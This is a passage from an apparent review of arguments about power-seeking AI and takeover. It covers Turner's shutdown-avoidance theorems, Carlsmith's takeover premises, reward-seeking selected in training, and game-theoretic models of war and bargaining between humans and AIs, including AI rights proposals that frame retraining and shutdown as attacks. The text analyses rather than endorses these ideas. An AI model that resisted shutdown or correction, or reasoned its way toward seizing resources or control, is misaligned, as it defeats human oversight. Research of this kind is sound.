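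Suppose an agent must choose between shutdown, which is permanent, and a corridor to three other outcomes, where it can settle in whichever it likes. If the reward for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown is worth 0.5 on average, and the best of the other three is worth 0.75. The corridor therefore gives the agent more power. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest reward, so an agent that cares only about its long-run reward will avoid shutdown three times in four. If the corridor led to 99 outcomes, the agent would avoid shutdown 99 times in 100.

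The theorem doesn't require random rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 10 in 6 of them, and one of the three outcomes on the right gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved a general version. If the options that follow one choice include a copy of the options that follow another, then at least as many assignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller, whatever the rewards are. A companion result covers agents that maximise their long-run average reward, and it applies wherever shutdown is one inescapable state among several places to end up. In Pac-Man, for example, most ways of scoring the game would give the player a reason not to die at once, including ways that have nothing to do with eating dots.

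### How far the theorem goes

Turner and colleagues proved their results for agents that act optimally in finite worlds they can fully observe, though they expect the main conclusions to hold more widely. They proved that such agents tend to avoid shutdown, but only conjectured that the agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They wrote that they did not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents disempower others.

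Even within the model, the move that gives more power is not always the better one. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes an example in which one move leads to a power of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but the first is optimal only a third of the time. The same numbers can arise on a road map with three towns, where a side road goes straight to two of them and a main road leads to the third and also joins the side road further on. The main road keeps all three towns within reach, but two times in three the best town is on the side road, and the main road would be a detour.

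### Carlsmith's six premises

The theorem concerns one link in a longer argument. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the whole chain in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which Thorstad restates. Carlsmith's premises are that by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems than misaligned ones that still look attractive enough to deploy.
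4. Some of these misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This will scale up until humanity is entirely disempowered.
6. That outcome will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise given the earlier ones, then multiplied the estimates. The result was about 5 per cent in 2021, which Carlsmith raised to more than 10 per cent in 2022. The third and fourth premises are supported by instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal. If that is true, misaligned systems will tend to seek power, and developers will struggle to find useful goals that don't give systems a reason to seek it.

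### Useful, wanted, and wanted at any price

Thorstad argues that people who appeal to instrumental convergence conflate three claims: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents will probably pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point where success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. The takeover argument needs the third claim. Thorstad thinks the usual arguments support the first but do not establish the third.

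Money illustrates the difference. It would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't necessarily rob a bank even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also values fairness and other people's welfare. Many people pursue money, but far fewer rob banks, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

Defenders usually answer that a misaligned AI would lack such scruples. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned, but it would have no reason to overthrow anyone. The argument works only if the AI gives human disempowerment far too little weight, or values something else so highly that it outweighs everything humans stand to lose.

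Some AI systems have learned the wrong goal. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, went on collecting keys and ignored the chests. Another, rewarded for leaving no tomatoes visibly dry, put a bucket over its head. Thorstad doubts that these examples tell us much about superintelligence, because the systems were very simple. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that language models understand instructions better than the key collector did. It is weak evidence about what they would do, because, as Thorstad also notes, a system that wanted to disempower people would have little to gain by saying so.

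Thorstad also objects that the theorems portray machines as wise enough to overthrow humanity but too foolish to see why they shouldn't. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives defenders a reasonable answer, since a con artist may understand honesty and still deceive people. But the thesis implies only that a clever machine could be indifferent to people, and how likely this is depends on how people build and train it.

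### Dreamland and the problem of counting

Thorstad objects to how Turner and colleagues count outcomes. Suppose the agent's makers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. Each state is harmless, such as a different way of counting sheep. If Dreamland contains nine states and the corridor still leads to three outcomes, the best of the twelve will be in Dreamland three times in four. The reasoning that implies agents will avoid shutdown therefore also implies that most agents should now choose to enter Dreamland.

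If that is right, developers can remove the danger with little effort. If it is wrong, that is probably because an intelligent agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In that case, counting the states on each side of the fork no longer predicts which way the agent will go.

Defenders can accept this and count only outcomes that differ by the agent's own standards. An AI that wants paperclips gets none in any part of Dreamland, so all nine states count as one, and the original result holds again. This seems a fair repair, but it makes the theorem less general. We can't tell which outcomes count as different without knowing what sort of thing the agent cares about, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed not to require that knowledge.

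Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on others it might have been given. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are more ways to harm her than to help her, so most ways of reassigning Thorstad's values among the possible outcomes would favour a crime, but Thorstad was never likely to have such values. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has made the same point about cars. Most arrangements of car parts don't produce a working car, but engineers don't choose arrangements at random.

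Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár offered a partial answer in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They assumed that training gives an agent a goal consistent with the rewards it received, but does not determine how it values unfamiliar situations. Under simplifying assumptions, they proved that such an agent is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. In the four-outcome case, suppose that training has fixed the value of shutdown at 0.5 and left the other three values random. The agent accepts shutdown only if all three are below 0.5, which happens one time in eight. If training has raised the value of shutdown to 0.9, the agent accepts it 73 per cent of the time. Developers can therefore make shutdown avoidance much less likely if they can control what the agent learns to value, but whether they can is an empirical question.

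### Gallow's objection

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asked which goals AIs would converge on if one assumed almost nothing about what they want. According to Thorstad, Gallow found only a few: keeping options open, keeping their present goals, and leaving less of the future to chance.

These overlap with Bostrom's list and would give an AI some reason to resist retraining, but they don't amount to a drive to take over the world. Gallow points out that disempowering humans might close off options, since it would leave the AI with fewer agents to deal with. A preference for keeping options open is also weaker than a determination to make them as secure as possible.

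Gallow therefore thinks that showing AIs will seek power in a dangerous way requires more substantial assumptions about them. Most defenders of the claim could agree, because they expect companies to build AIs that plan ahead, compete for customers and carry out large projects, rather than AIs with random goals. Such work requires money and influence much more often than pursuing random goals does. Defenders then have to argue from facts about companies and training, which don't follow from a theorem about all possible goals.

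### Carlsmith's later framework

Carlsmith later divided the question of whether an AI would try to take over into three: whether it can make plans and carry them out, whether it cares about results in the world over a long enough period, and whether it would expect to do better by attempting a takeover than by behaving well. The period matters because an AI that only wants to fetch coffee in the next five minutes would gain nothing from a takeover that takes longer than that.

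Five factors determine whether the AI would do better by attempting a takeover: how much it would gain by succeeding, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be, how much it dislikes the methods it would need, and how good its best peaceful alternative is. In the earlier calculation for an AI with appetite and no fear, a takeover was worth 100 points, working quietly was worth 10, and failure was worth 0. The next table changes one factor at a time, and each change carries over to the rows below.

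| Change | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| None | More than 10% |
| The peaceful alternative is worth 40 points | More than 40% |
| Failure costs the AI 50 points | More than 60% |
| The AI counts the methods as a loss of 20 points | More than 73% |

With these numbers, an AI that had an even chance of success would cooperate. But an AI that was certain to succeed would get 80 points from a takeover and 40 from cooperating, and the penalty for failure wouldn't matter to it. An AI with many routes to power could also avoid the methods it disliked. Carlsmith concludes that the classic argument relies heavily on AIs that could take over very easily and in many ways. Carlsmith sees no clean argument that weaker systems will seek power, only a list of challenges that become more worrying as takeover gets easier. In reply to comments on this framework, Carlsmith conceded that the discussion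 of instrumental convergence was one of the weakest parts of the original report. Thorstad, Garfinkel and others had criticised the report on similar grounds.

Carlsmith also answers the bank robbery example. Few people found a company in the hope of making a billion dollars, because the effort is too great for the chance of success, but most would cross the street to collect a cheque for a billion. People's modest behaviour may therefore reflect how hard power is to get. However, collecting the cheque hurts nobody, so although the example shows that people want more when it is easy to get, it doesn't show that they would abandon their scruples.

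### The same gap in the argument about states

Mearsheimer's critics found a similar gap in his argument. They could accept that power makes a state safer and still deny that a state wanting safety must try to dominate its region. Schweller and Kydd likewise denied that states would have reason to fight each other if all of them sought only security. In Slenzok's example, a government stops buying tanks because it also wants schools, and in Thorstad's, an agent does not rob the bank because it also values fairness. In both cases, the usefulness of power leads to domination only if the government or agent will sacrifice nearly everything else for power.

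The distinction between having power and trying to get it also applies here. The agent in the four-outcome case gains its options by walking down a corridor, and nobody blocks it or is alarmed when it sets off. But a state that tries to dominate its neighbours may provoke them into an alliance, and an AI that seizes computers may provoke its makers into switching it off. Neither the definition of power nor the theorem includes other parties who respond. Unlike Bostrom's superintelligence, an AI of roughly human strength could not ignore them.

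### Selection among states and among AIs

A second argument for the same conclusion starts from competition rather than from what most goals have in common. In *Theory of International Politics*, Waltz compared states to firms in a market. A firm that ignores its costs goes bankrupt, whatever its owners wanted, and the survivors look as though they had all set out to make a profit. States that neglect their power likewise fall to others or lose influence, and the rest copy whoever does best. Eventually the world would be made up of states that attend to power, even if few did at first.

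This selection depends on anarchy, in which no authority rescues states that neglect their defence. It is also fairly weak today. Altman found that attempts to conquer whole states have become rare since 1945, so a careless government is more likely to lose influence than to lose its country. Selection also does not clearly favour aggressors, since most of the bids for regional dominance that Mearsheimer discusses failed, and a state that fails badly enough may not survive. It favours states that can avoid defeat, and that description fits security-seekers at least as well as power-seekers.

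The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks applied the idea to machines in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that they pass on their traits, and that some traits help them spread. AI systems could meet all three conditions. Hendrycks argued that companies and armies under competitive pressure will give AIs more work and less supervision, and that the AIs that spread most will often be those that are good at gaining influence, by deception if necessary.

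But people choose which AIs to copy, much as farmers choose which animals to breed, and centuries of breeding made cattle tamer. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models this kind of selection. A lineage consists of copies of one agent that share a tendency to choose one objective over another, and which copies persist depends on what people reward. All copies face the same conditions at the same time, so a lineage that always makes the same choice dies out when people reward the opposite choice.

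Suppose that people reward getting the task done in 80 per cent of generations and reward the alternative in the rest, and that only rewarded copies leave successors. A lineage that always puts the task first has about a 1 per cent chance of lasting 20 generations. One that puts the task first 80 per cent of the time keeps about 61 per cent of its copies per generation over the long run, more than with any other mixture, compared with 39 per cent for a lineage that does so 99 per cent of the time. This process favours AIs whose behaviour matches what people reward, and it produces power-seekers only if people reward power-seeking.

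Customers might favour deceptive AIs without realising it, because they can reward only what they see, and an AI that hides its mistakes may look better than one that admits them. Or they may see the problem but feel unable to act on it because a rival is gaining an advantage from the same system. Hendrycks's argument is strongest in this second case, which resembles anarchy. AIs would still spread under a government with the power to regulate them, but the government could change which ones spread.

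### Selection inside training

Companies also select among behaviours before they release a system. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that a formula from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, describes what happens to any trait along the way. When a given answer always shows the trait to the same degree, the equation reduces to

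change in average trait = Cov(ω, *s*).

Here *s* measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Cov, the covariance, is positive if answers that show more of the trait tend to gain probability, whether or not the trait causes the gain.

Suppose a model requests more computer access than it needs in 20 per cent of its attempts. Those attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because extra access sometimes helps, and the others succeed 40 per cent of the time. If each training step makes attempts more common in proportion to their success rate, the share with unnecessary requests rises to 27 per cent after one step and about 94 per cent after ten. If the grader penalises unnecessary requests, so that those attempts score only 30 per cent, their share falls to about 1 per cent after ten steps.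 Training can produce either result without anyone intending it and without the model having worked out that power is useful.

Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a small language model that answered arithmetic questions. Each question came with a suggested answer, which was right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time, depending on the version of the experiment. The model earned reward only for correct answers, whether or not they matched the suggestion. The equation closely tracked how much wrong suggestions came to sway the model. In a simpler simulation, traits linked to success spread, traits linked to failure declined, and a trait that never showed in actions could not spread. The language-model experiment studied deference rather than power-seeking, but the same mathematics applies to both.

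Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, studies which pressures make a trait more common. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures those pressures separately so that developers can act on the cause. They tested it on several models and training set-ups. *Physics of RL* proposes that one such pressure is varied training, which makes reward-seeking more likely. In its toy model, enough variety can make reward-seeking dominant even if it was very unlikely at the start.

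A simplified calculation shows how training in varied environments can favor reward-seeking. Suppose that a model has a habit suited to each environment, that reward-seeking starts out a million times weaker than any of these habits, and that each round of training doubles the strength of every strategy that worked. After 40 rounds in a single environment, the local habit and reward-seeking have both doubled 40 times, so reward-seeking is still a million times weaker. If developers split the 40 rounds evenly between two environments, each habit doubles only 20 times, while reward-seeking works in both and doubles 40 times. Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, reward-seeking has caught up.

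The evidence from large models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, compared four stages of one OpenAI training run that did not include safety training. It found that models from later stages sided more with what they believed their grader wanted. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect.

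A reward-seeker also does not necessarily seek power. It wants a high score on its present task, and if that task ends in ten minutes, power may be of little use to it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that selection could just as plausibly produce related motives, which carry different risks. For example, an AI that wanted its makers to keep and deploy it would have reason to plan much further ahead and to care what happened to its rivals.

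This selection doesn't require anarchy. AIs are trained under a stricter authority than any state has faced, since the developer sets the tasks, assigns the scores and can delete the result. If power-seeking spreads during training, the developer has rewarded it by mistake and can respond by correcting the grader, without needing a treaty with the AI. But suppose the developer has competitors, the correction takes six months and customers won't wait. A careful company then loses business to a careless one, unless a law requires both to do the work. A government could pass such a law for two companies in its own country, but companies in rival countries have no common government to pass one.

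## Humans and AIs modelled as rival powers, 2022 to 2026

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers what might happen once AIs are strong enough to resist correction by their developers. Goldstein places the analysis in the realist tradition because it looks for the causes of war in the two sides' relative power and incentives, rather than in the character of their leaders. The analysis covers AIs that have goals that conflict with people's, can anticipate what others will do, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. Much weaker AIs would be little threat, and Goldstein thinks models of strategy do not apply to much stronger ones, just as they do not apply to people who step on anthills.

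These AIs could fight a war without a government of their own. Goldstein points out that most wars today are civil wars, and that AIs without rights inside human countries might resemble an oppressed ethnic group. They could first go on strike at the companies that use them, then pool money, and eventually pay for their own police.

### Fearon's bargaining model

A conflict of interests doesn't have to end in war, since war destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. In 1995 Fearon asked why rational governments don't always avoid this loss by dividing the disputed goods beforehand. Goldstein applies Fearon's model to humans and AIs.

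Suppose the two sides dispute resources worth 1 in total. If they fight, humans win with probability *p*, the winner takes whatever is left, and the war destroys a share *d*. On average, war is then worth *p*(1 − *d*) to humans and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to the AIs. Humans prefer peace if it gives them more than the first amount, and the AIs prefer it if it leaves them more than the second. Both therefore prefer peace when the humans' share is between

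*p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

The distance between these limits is always *d*, so the more a war would destroy, the more room there is to bargain. If the sides are evenly matched and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, any human share between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than fighting. (Goldstein's paper misprints the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which here would also be 0.4 and leave no room at all.)

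The deal may still be bad for the weaker side. If humans had only a one in ten chance of winning a war, they could expect a deal to give them between 0.08 and 0.28 of the world's resources. People could therefore lose control of most resources without a war, by accepting terms that fighting would not improve. The bargaining model gives much more reason to doubt that a takeover would be violent than to doubt that it would happen.

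### Why bargaining might fail

Goldstein gives three causes of war that seem especially likely between humans and AIs: disagreement about who would win, shifts in power, and a lack of obvious limits that both sides could observe.

Suppose humans think they have a 90 per cent chance of winning, while the AIs put their own chance at 40 per cent. With *d* at 0.2, humans will insist on at least 0.72 and the AIs on at least 0.32, a total of 1.04, which is more than there is to divide. At this value of *d*, bargaining fails whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 per cent. Goldstein expects such disagreements because nobody can convert an AI's test scores into odds of military victory, and there has been no earlier war between humans and AIs to learn from. AIs may also interpret evidence differently, some people may refuse to believe that a machine could be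 an adversary, and both sides would have reasons to bluff.

The danger comes from overconfidence. Goldstein recognises that uncertainty does no harm by itself. If each side gave itself only a 40 per cent chance of winning, the range of acceptable deals would widen to between 0.32 and 0.68.

A shift in power can cause war even if both sides agree on their chances of winning. Suppose there are two rounds, each with resources worth 1. War destroys 20% of the resources, and whoever wins a war in the first round takes what is left in both. Humans have a 0.9 chance of winning now, but AIs are improving, and by the second round humans' chance will be 0.1. Attacking now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to humans. With peace, they can get at most 1 in the first round and 0.28 in the second, because by then the AIs could get 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 by fighting. That comes to 1.28, so humans do better to attack.

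The AIs would promise humans a larger share in the second round to avoid this, and both sides would gain if the promise could be enforced. But nobody could make the AIs keep it once they were stronger, which is the same commitment problem that Mearsheimer's states face.

Fearon argued in 1996 that rational parties may still be able to bargain if power shifts gradually. Adding a third round to the example shows why. War at the start is now worth 2.16 to humans. If their chance of winning drops to 0.1 in the second round and stays there, the best possible peace is worth only 1.56. If it drops to 0.5 in the second round and 0.1 in the third, the AIs would get only 0.8 of the remaining 2 by fighting in the second round, so humans can keep as much as 1.2. The best peace is then worth 2.20, and humans no longer gain by attacking. Goldstein therefore recommends limiting how fast AIs improve, and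 in particular their ability to improve other AIs.

Some concessions themselves shift the balance of power. Fearon's example was the Golan Heights, high ground that gives a military advantage to whoever holds it. Goldstein thinks an off switch would raise the same difficulty, because an AI that agreed to one would be less able to defend the rest of the bargain. An agreement to let AIs improve themselves would weaken humans in the same way.

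Goldstein's third cause concerns how far a war would spread. If both sides fight a limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If only one side fights a total war, it gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. This is an assurance game, in which a side should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that enemies often settle on conspicuous limits without negotiating, such as stopping at a coastline or not using gas, and he called these limits focal points. They work better when each side can answer a violation in kind, but AIs may have no cities or civilians, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

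Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica, or publishing a list of which computing cluster AIs would lose for each human city they destroyed. The list would at least threaten something AIs already have. A territory would also give them a secure base, which could cause the shift in power that Goldstein wants to avoid.

For a realist, Goldstein relies heavily on shared culture. He describes peace among humans as dependent on conventions and institutions that may not extend to AIs, and his proposed remedies include more trade and a democratic AI state. The democratic peace is well supported among human countries, but researchers still dispute its cause, so they can't tell whether it would apply to a state whose voters can copy themselves.

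### Rights and contracts as a way out

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, Salib and Goldstein (2026) start from current law, under which an AI is its developer's property and the developer may delete or retrain it at any time. They expect developers to do this even to AIs that are only partly misaligned, because an AI whose goals overlap with the developer's by 40 per cent is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. If the AI resisted, the police and eventually the army would side with the developer. The developer would benefit from shutting the AI down, while everyone else would share the risk of retaliation.

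They represent this situation with the following payoffs. The AIs' payoff comes first, and a human "attack" includes shutdown and retraining.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AIs ignore humans | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Salib and Goldstein model the relationship between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. This result depends on the assumption that attacking is better than being attacked, for which they cite Jervis. They acknowledge that the situation might instead be an assurance game, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

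Threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't help, because they already expect deletion. A simple right not to be deleted wouldn't reliably help either. Suppose that under such a right, an AI that obeys gets 1,500 and the humans who exploit it get 3,500. The AI obeys because fighting would bring it only 1,000, and humans exploit it because ignoring it would bring them only 3,000. But this peace is fragile. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give up at least 1,000 to keep the AI obedient, which would leave them with less than they get by ignoring it. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the right, because every point it gives the AI comes from them.

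Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. Without enforcement, each such sale is a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the one at the start of this report. If courts make cheats pay damages, cheating an honest partner brings 2 points instead of 5, so both sides prefer the 3 points they each get when both keep their word. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue stops people from extorting it back.

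Each sale is worth far less than a takeover, but the two sides can keep trading. After 1,667 sales that each give both sides 3 points, each side has more than the 5,000 points that a successful surprise attack would have earned the attacker.

Salib and Goldstein's proposal to grant AIs rights is essentially Keohane's remedy, with the advantage that courts already exist. They reply to realists that company managers, police officers and judges do not live under anarchy, and that most of them follow the law. They add that law would be useful even if it couldn't change anyone's payoffs, because trade turns the situation into an assurance game in which peace and mutual attack are both stable, and granting rights would show AIs that humans intend peace.

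### How patient and trusting the two sides must be

The figure of 1,667 does not include discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more rounds of trade, but that is true only if the discounting is very slight. If each sale counts *w* times as much as the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − *w*), which exceeds 5,000 only when *w* is above 0.9994. At 0.999, it is worth just 3,000. The requirement is easy to meet if the two sides trade every minute, but very hard if they trade once a year. The argument therefore works only if trade is frequent or valuable enough to compare with everything a winner could seize.

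Trade must also be worth considerably more than an attack before it can overcome distrust. If peaceful trade is worth 5,001, a side should cooperate only when it is 99.9 per cent sure that the other will. At 6,000 the side needs to be 50 per cent sure, and at 10,000 about 17 per cent.

To build this trust, Salib and Goldstein would grant AIs rights early, while they are still weak enough for humans to exploit freely. This would be a costly signal, since humans who meant to exploit AIs would give up more by sending it. They also say an early grant would not be dangerous, because people would unite to override AI rights if some AIs tried to seize power. This precaution is sensible, but it makes the promise less valuable to a peaceful AI, which could lose all its rights because of what another AI did.

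### Whether AIs would still need people

Trade can keep the peace between humans and AIs only if humans have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Their example is a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer should hire the accountant, because doing the work herself would cost her $500 in lost fees.

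An AI might hire people to look after its servers if computer chips were its scarcest resource, since people don't need those chips to live. But Salib and Goldstein concede that if its scarcest resource were energy, which people do need, the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and let humans starve.

Comparative advantage shows that trading is better than not trading, but not that it is better than taking the other party's property. A lawyer hires an accountant partly because she can't take over his office and its contents. An AI that could easily take what people own would compare the value of their work with the value of the land and energy they use.

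There is reasonable evidence that trade makes violence less likely among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite Saumitra Jha's finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. In an experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But none of these people could have replaced their trading partners with machines, so the studies are weak evidence about an AI that could.

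In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) asks why a superintelligence that cared nothing for people would leave them anything. Suppose it wants zinc that people own. If people can punish theft, and punishing it would hurt them less than losing the zinc, the AI is better off buying the zinc. Thompson then weakens the human position in three steps.

If people can't punish the AI but can move to a rival's territory, it has to limit what it takes to keep them from leaving. If they can't leave either, a patient AI still has an interest in how much they produce. Thompson takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure autocrat takes only part of what subjects make so that there is more to take next year. Even an AI with no lasting interest in people might pay them in advance, because they could otherwise produce only what they need to survive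 and leave it nothing to steal. Thompson borrows this step from Peter Leeson's study of bandits and traders in west central Africa before colonial rule. On this account, the worst outcome requires an AI that people can neither punish nor escape and that is too short-sighted to care about future production.

This makes plunder less certain than Bostrom suggested, but the autocrat holds back only because he needs his subjects. Suppose an AI can either tax people 40 units a year for ever, or seize 500 units once and leave them unable to produce anything. It prefers to tax if it values each year's income at more than 92 per cent of the previous year's. But if its own machines could make 60 units a year from the same land and energy, it would do better to replace people, however patient it was, and they could not affect it by refusing to work.

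Thompson presents this as an optimistic view of a future with superintelligence, but the argument is mostly about survival. People under a rational autocrat have still lost control of their future, which is the definition of takeover used in this report.

### Moderate power and a single human side

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AIs of moderate power, strong enough to threaten humans but not to win without serious losses. They accept that rights would not restrain an AI that could win with trivial losses and had no use for human work. In Fearon's model, if an AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning a war that would destroy 1 per cent of the world's resources, it would leave humans at most about 2 per cent of those resources.

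An AI with moderate power could use its earnings to buy chips or political influence until it no longer needed to cooperate, so giving AIs rights could delay a conflict and make it worse. Humans who foresaw this would have the motive for preventive war described earlier. Salib and Goldstein would therefore forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, and would deny them rights to privacy or unlimited copying. They also suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked, since this would hurt AIs much more than people. These measures would help, but they all require humans to inspect and punish AIs, which may not be possible once AIs have moderate power.

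The models also treat humanity as one player, and one of Salib and Goldstein's own examples shows why this is a problem. When the Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants of Jewish descent, foreign traders became reluctant to deal with Portugal at all. The country as a whole lost, but the Inquisition used the money to find more victims, and the king could do little to stop it. Similarly, a company that profits by breaking its contracts with AIs could endanger everyone else. A government can restrain companies at home more easily than it can restrain those in a rival country.

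### Several AIs instead of one

Salib and Goldstein defend the assumption that AIs form a single side by noting that the first very capable AI might have no equals, and that copies with identical goals might act together. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask when one AI would defeat all the others in *The Polarity Problem*, a 2023 draft.

Let *A* be the time the leading AI needs to prepare an attack, *D* the time its rival needs to prepare a defence, and *L* the rival's lag. The leader wins if

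*A* < *L* + *D*.

If an attack takes 30 days to prepare, a defence takes 20 and the rival is 15 days behind, the leader strikes on day 30, five days before the rival's defence is ready. If the rival is only 5 days behind, its defence is ready on day 25 and both survive. The time each AI takes to become powerful does not affect the result, because the model assumes it is the same for both. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's illustration, the rival is months behind, while attacks and defences take days. Their example probabilities then imply at least a 92 per cent chance that only one AI survives.

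The model assumes that the leader attacks its rival as soon as it can and that the two never bargain. This is close to offensive realism and leaves out the deals that Fearon's model allows. But a leader whose rival is catching up faces the same shift in power as humans facing an improving AI, so the leader might reject a deal anyway.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think people would be safer with several AIs than with one. If each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, building only one gives people a 10 per cent chance of a friendly superintelligence, but if there are many, about a tenth will be friendly, and humans may be able to join a coalition with them, as small states do with larger ones. This assumes that the AIs are aligned or misaligned independently of each other. If companies train them in similar ways, they may share the same flaw, and having many would be little better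 than having one. The historical record of balancing is also mixed, since threatened states often left the fighting to others until it was too late. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that even if the AIs did balance one another, humans could suffer as bystanders in a long war between them.

Very capable AIs might avoid such a war. They could perhaps inspect each other's code to learn each other's strength and intentions, or alter their own code so that they had to keep a promise. Either would solve a problem that human governments have never fully solved. A ruinous war could then happen only if at least one AI did not mind the losses, or if AIs became able to fight before they could make reliable agreements.

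Training might produce a spiteful AI that values a rival's losses for their own sake. An AI that opened its code to a rival might also expose weaknesses, so the leading AIs could be slow to do this while competing. The ability to make binding commitments can cause wars too. If two AIs each commit irrevocably to demanding 60 per cent of a disputed resource, they will fight, although each would have preferred an even split. This could happen even between obedient AIs, if their owners gave them a bargaining strategy without foreseeing where it would lead. AIs that cooperate very well with one another might also do so at humanity's expense.

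### Training AIs to live with others

The models discussed so far take the AIs' goals as given and focus on changing their incentives. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that developers have to make cooperation part of how they design AI from the start. Four of the five authors list Google DeepMind as an affiliation.

Trivedi and colleagues object that developers mostly train and test AI on material that doesn't react to it, such as fixed collections of text and fixed exams. In real use, people, organisations and other AIs change their behaviour in response. They imagine three competing reservation systems that make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. Restaurants' own systems respond by overbooking, and the restaurants end up fully booked but with many empty tables, even though each AI has done what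 its owner wanted. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the more aggressively an AI exploits a pattern in others' behaviour, the faster the others adapt and the pattern disappears.

Simpler software has already caused similar trouble. Trivedi and colleagues cite pricing algorithms that learned to keep prices above competitive levels without communicating, and automated trading that contributed to the 2010 stock market Flash Crash. These cases support their claim that well-behaved systems can do harm together. They are weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might predict others' reactions much better, though that ability wouldn't give it a reason to respect people's interests.

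Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" to mean the process by which a society settles on good arrangements and avoids bad ones. In an assurance game, that means getting everyone to hunt the stag. They recommend testing AIs against opponents that adapt, designing institutions alongside the AIs, and preserving people's ability to make their own decisions. These measures would help most with AIs whose goals are broadly acceptable, because a misaligned AI could use the same cooperative skills to find allies against its makers.

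Constructivists would agree that developers should not treat AIs' goals as fixed. They would also question modelling AIs as a single side. Two AIs with the same architecture might have no more loyalty to each other than two people with the same blood type, especially if they worked for different countries. Goldstein accepts part of this, and suggests giving AIs a strong national identity within existing human states. In the same paper, Goldstein warns that relations between humans and AIs could come to resemble the worst ethnic conflicts if people treat AIs as inferior outsiders or blame them for unemployment.

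In Wendt's story, two strangers, ego and alter, learn what to expect of each other through a series of gestures. Between humans and AIs, the opening gesture could be laws that treat a capable AI as property its owner may delete, or the early grant of rights that Salib and Goldstein propose. But unlike Wendt's strangers, humans can rewrite the other party by retraining it. Salib and Goldstein count retraining as an attack, which it is for an AI that already has goals it wants to keep, but it is closer to an upbringing for an AI whose goals are still forming. Developers therefore have their best chance of avoiding the conflict before an AI has settled goals and the strength to defend them. If training has already produced an AI that wants to acquire resources, friendly treatment alone is unlikely to change that.

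## Arguments that countries are locked in an AI race, 2013 to 2026

Developers need time to shape an AI before its goals settle, but a developer with a competitor close behind may think it doesn't have that time. Arguments that countries are locked in an AI race start from this pressure. They differ over what the winner would gain, what the loser would suffer, and how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI.

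### Trading safety for speed

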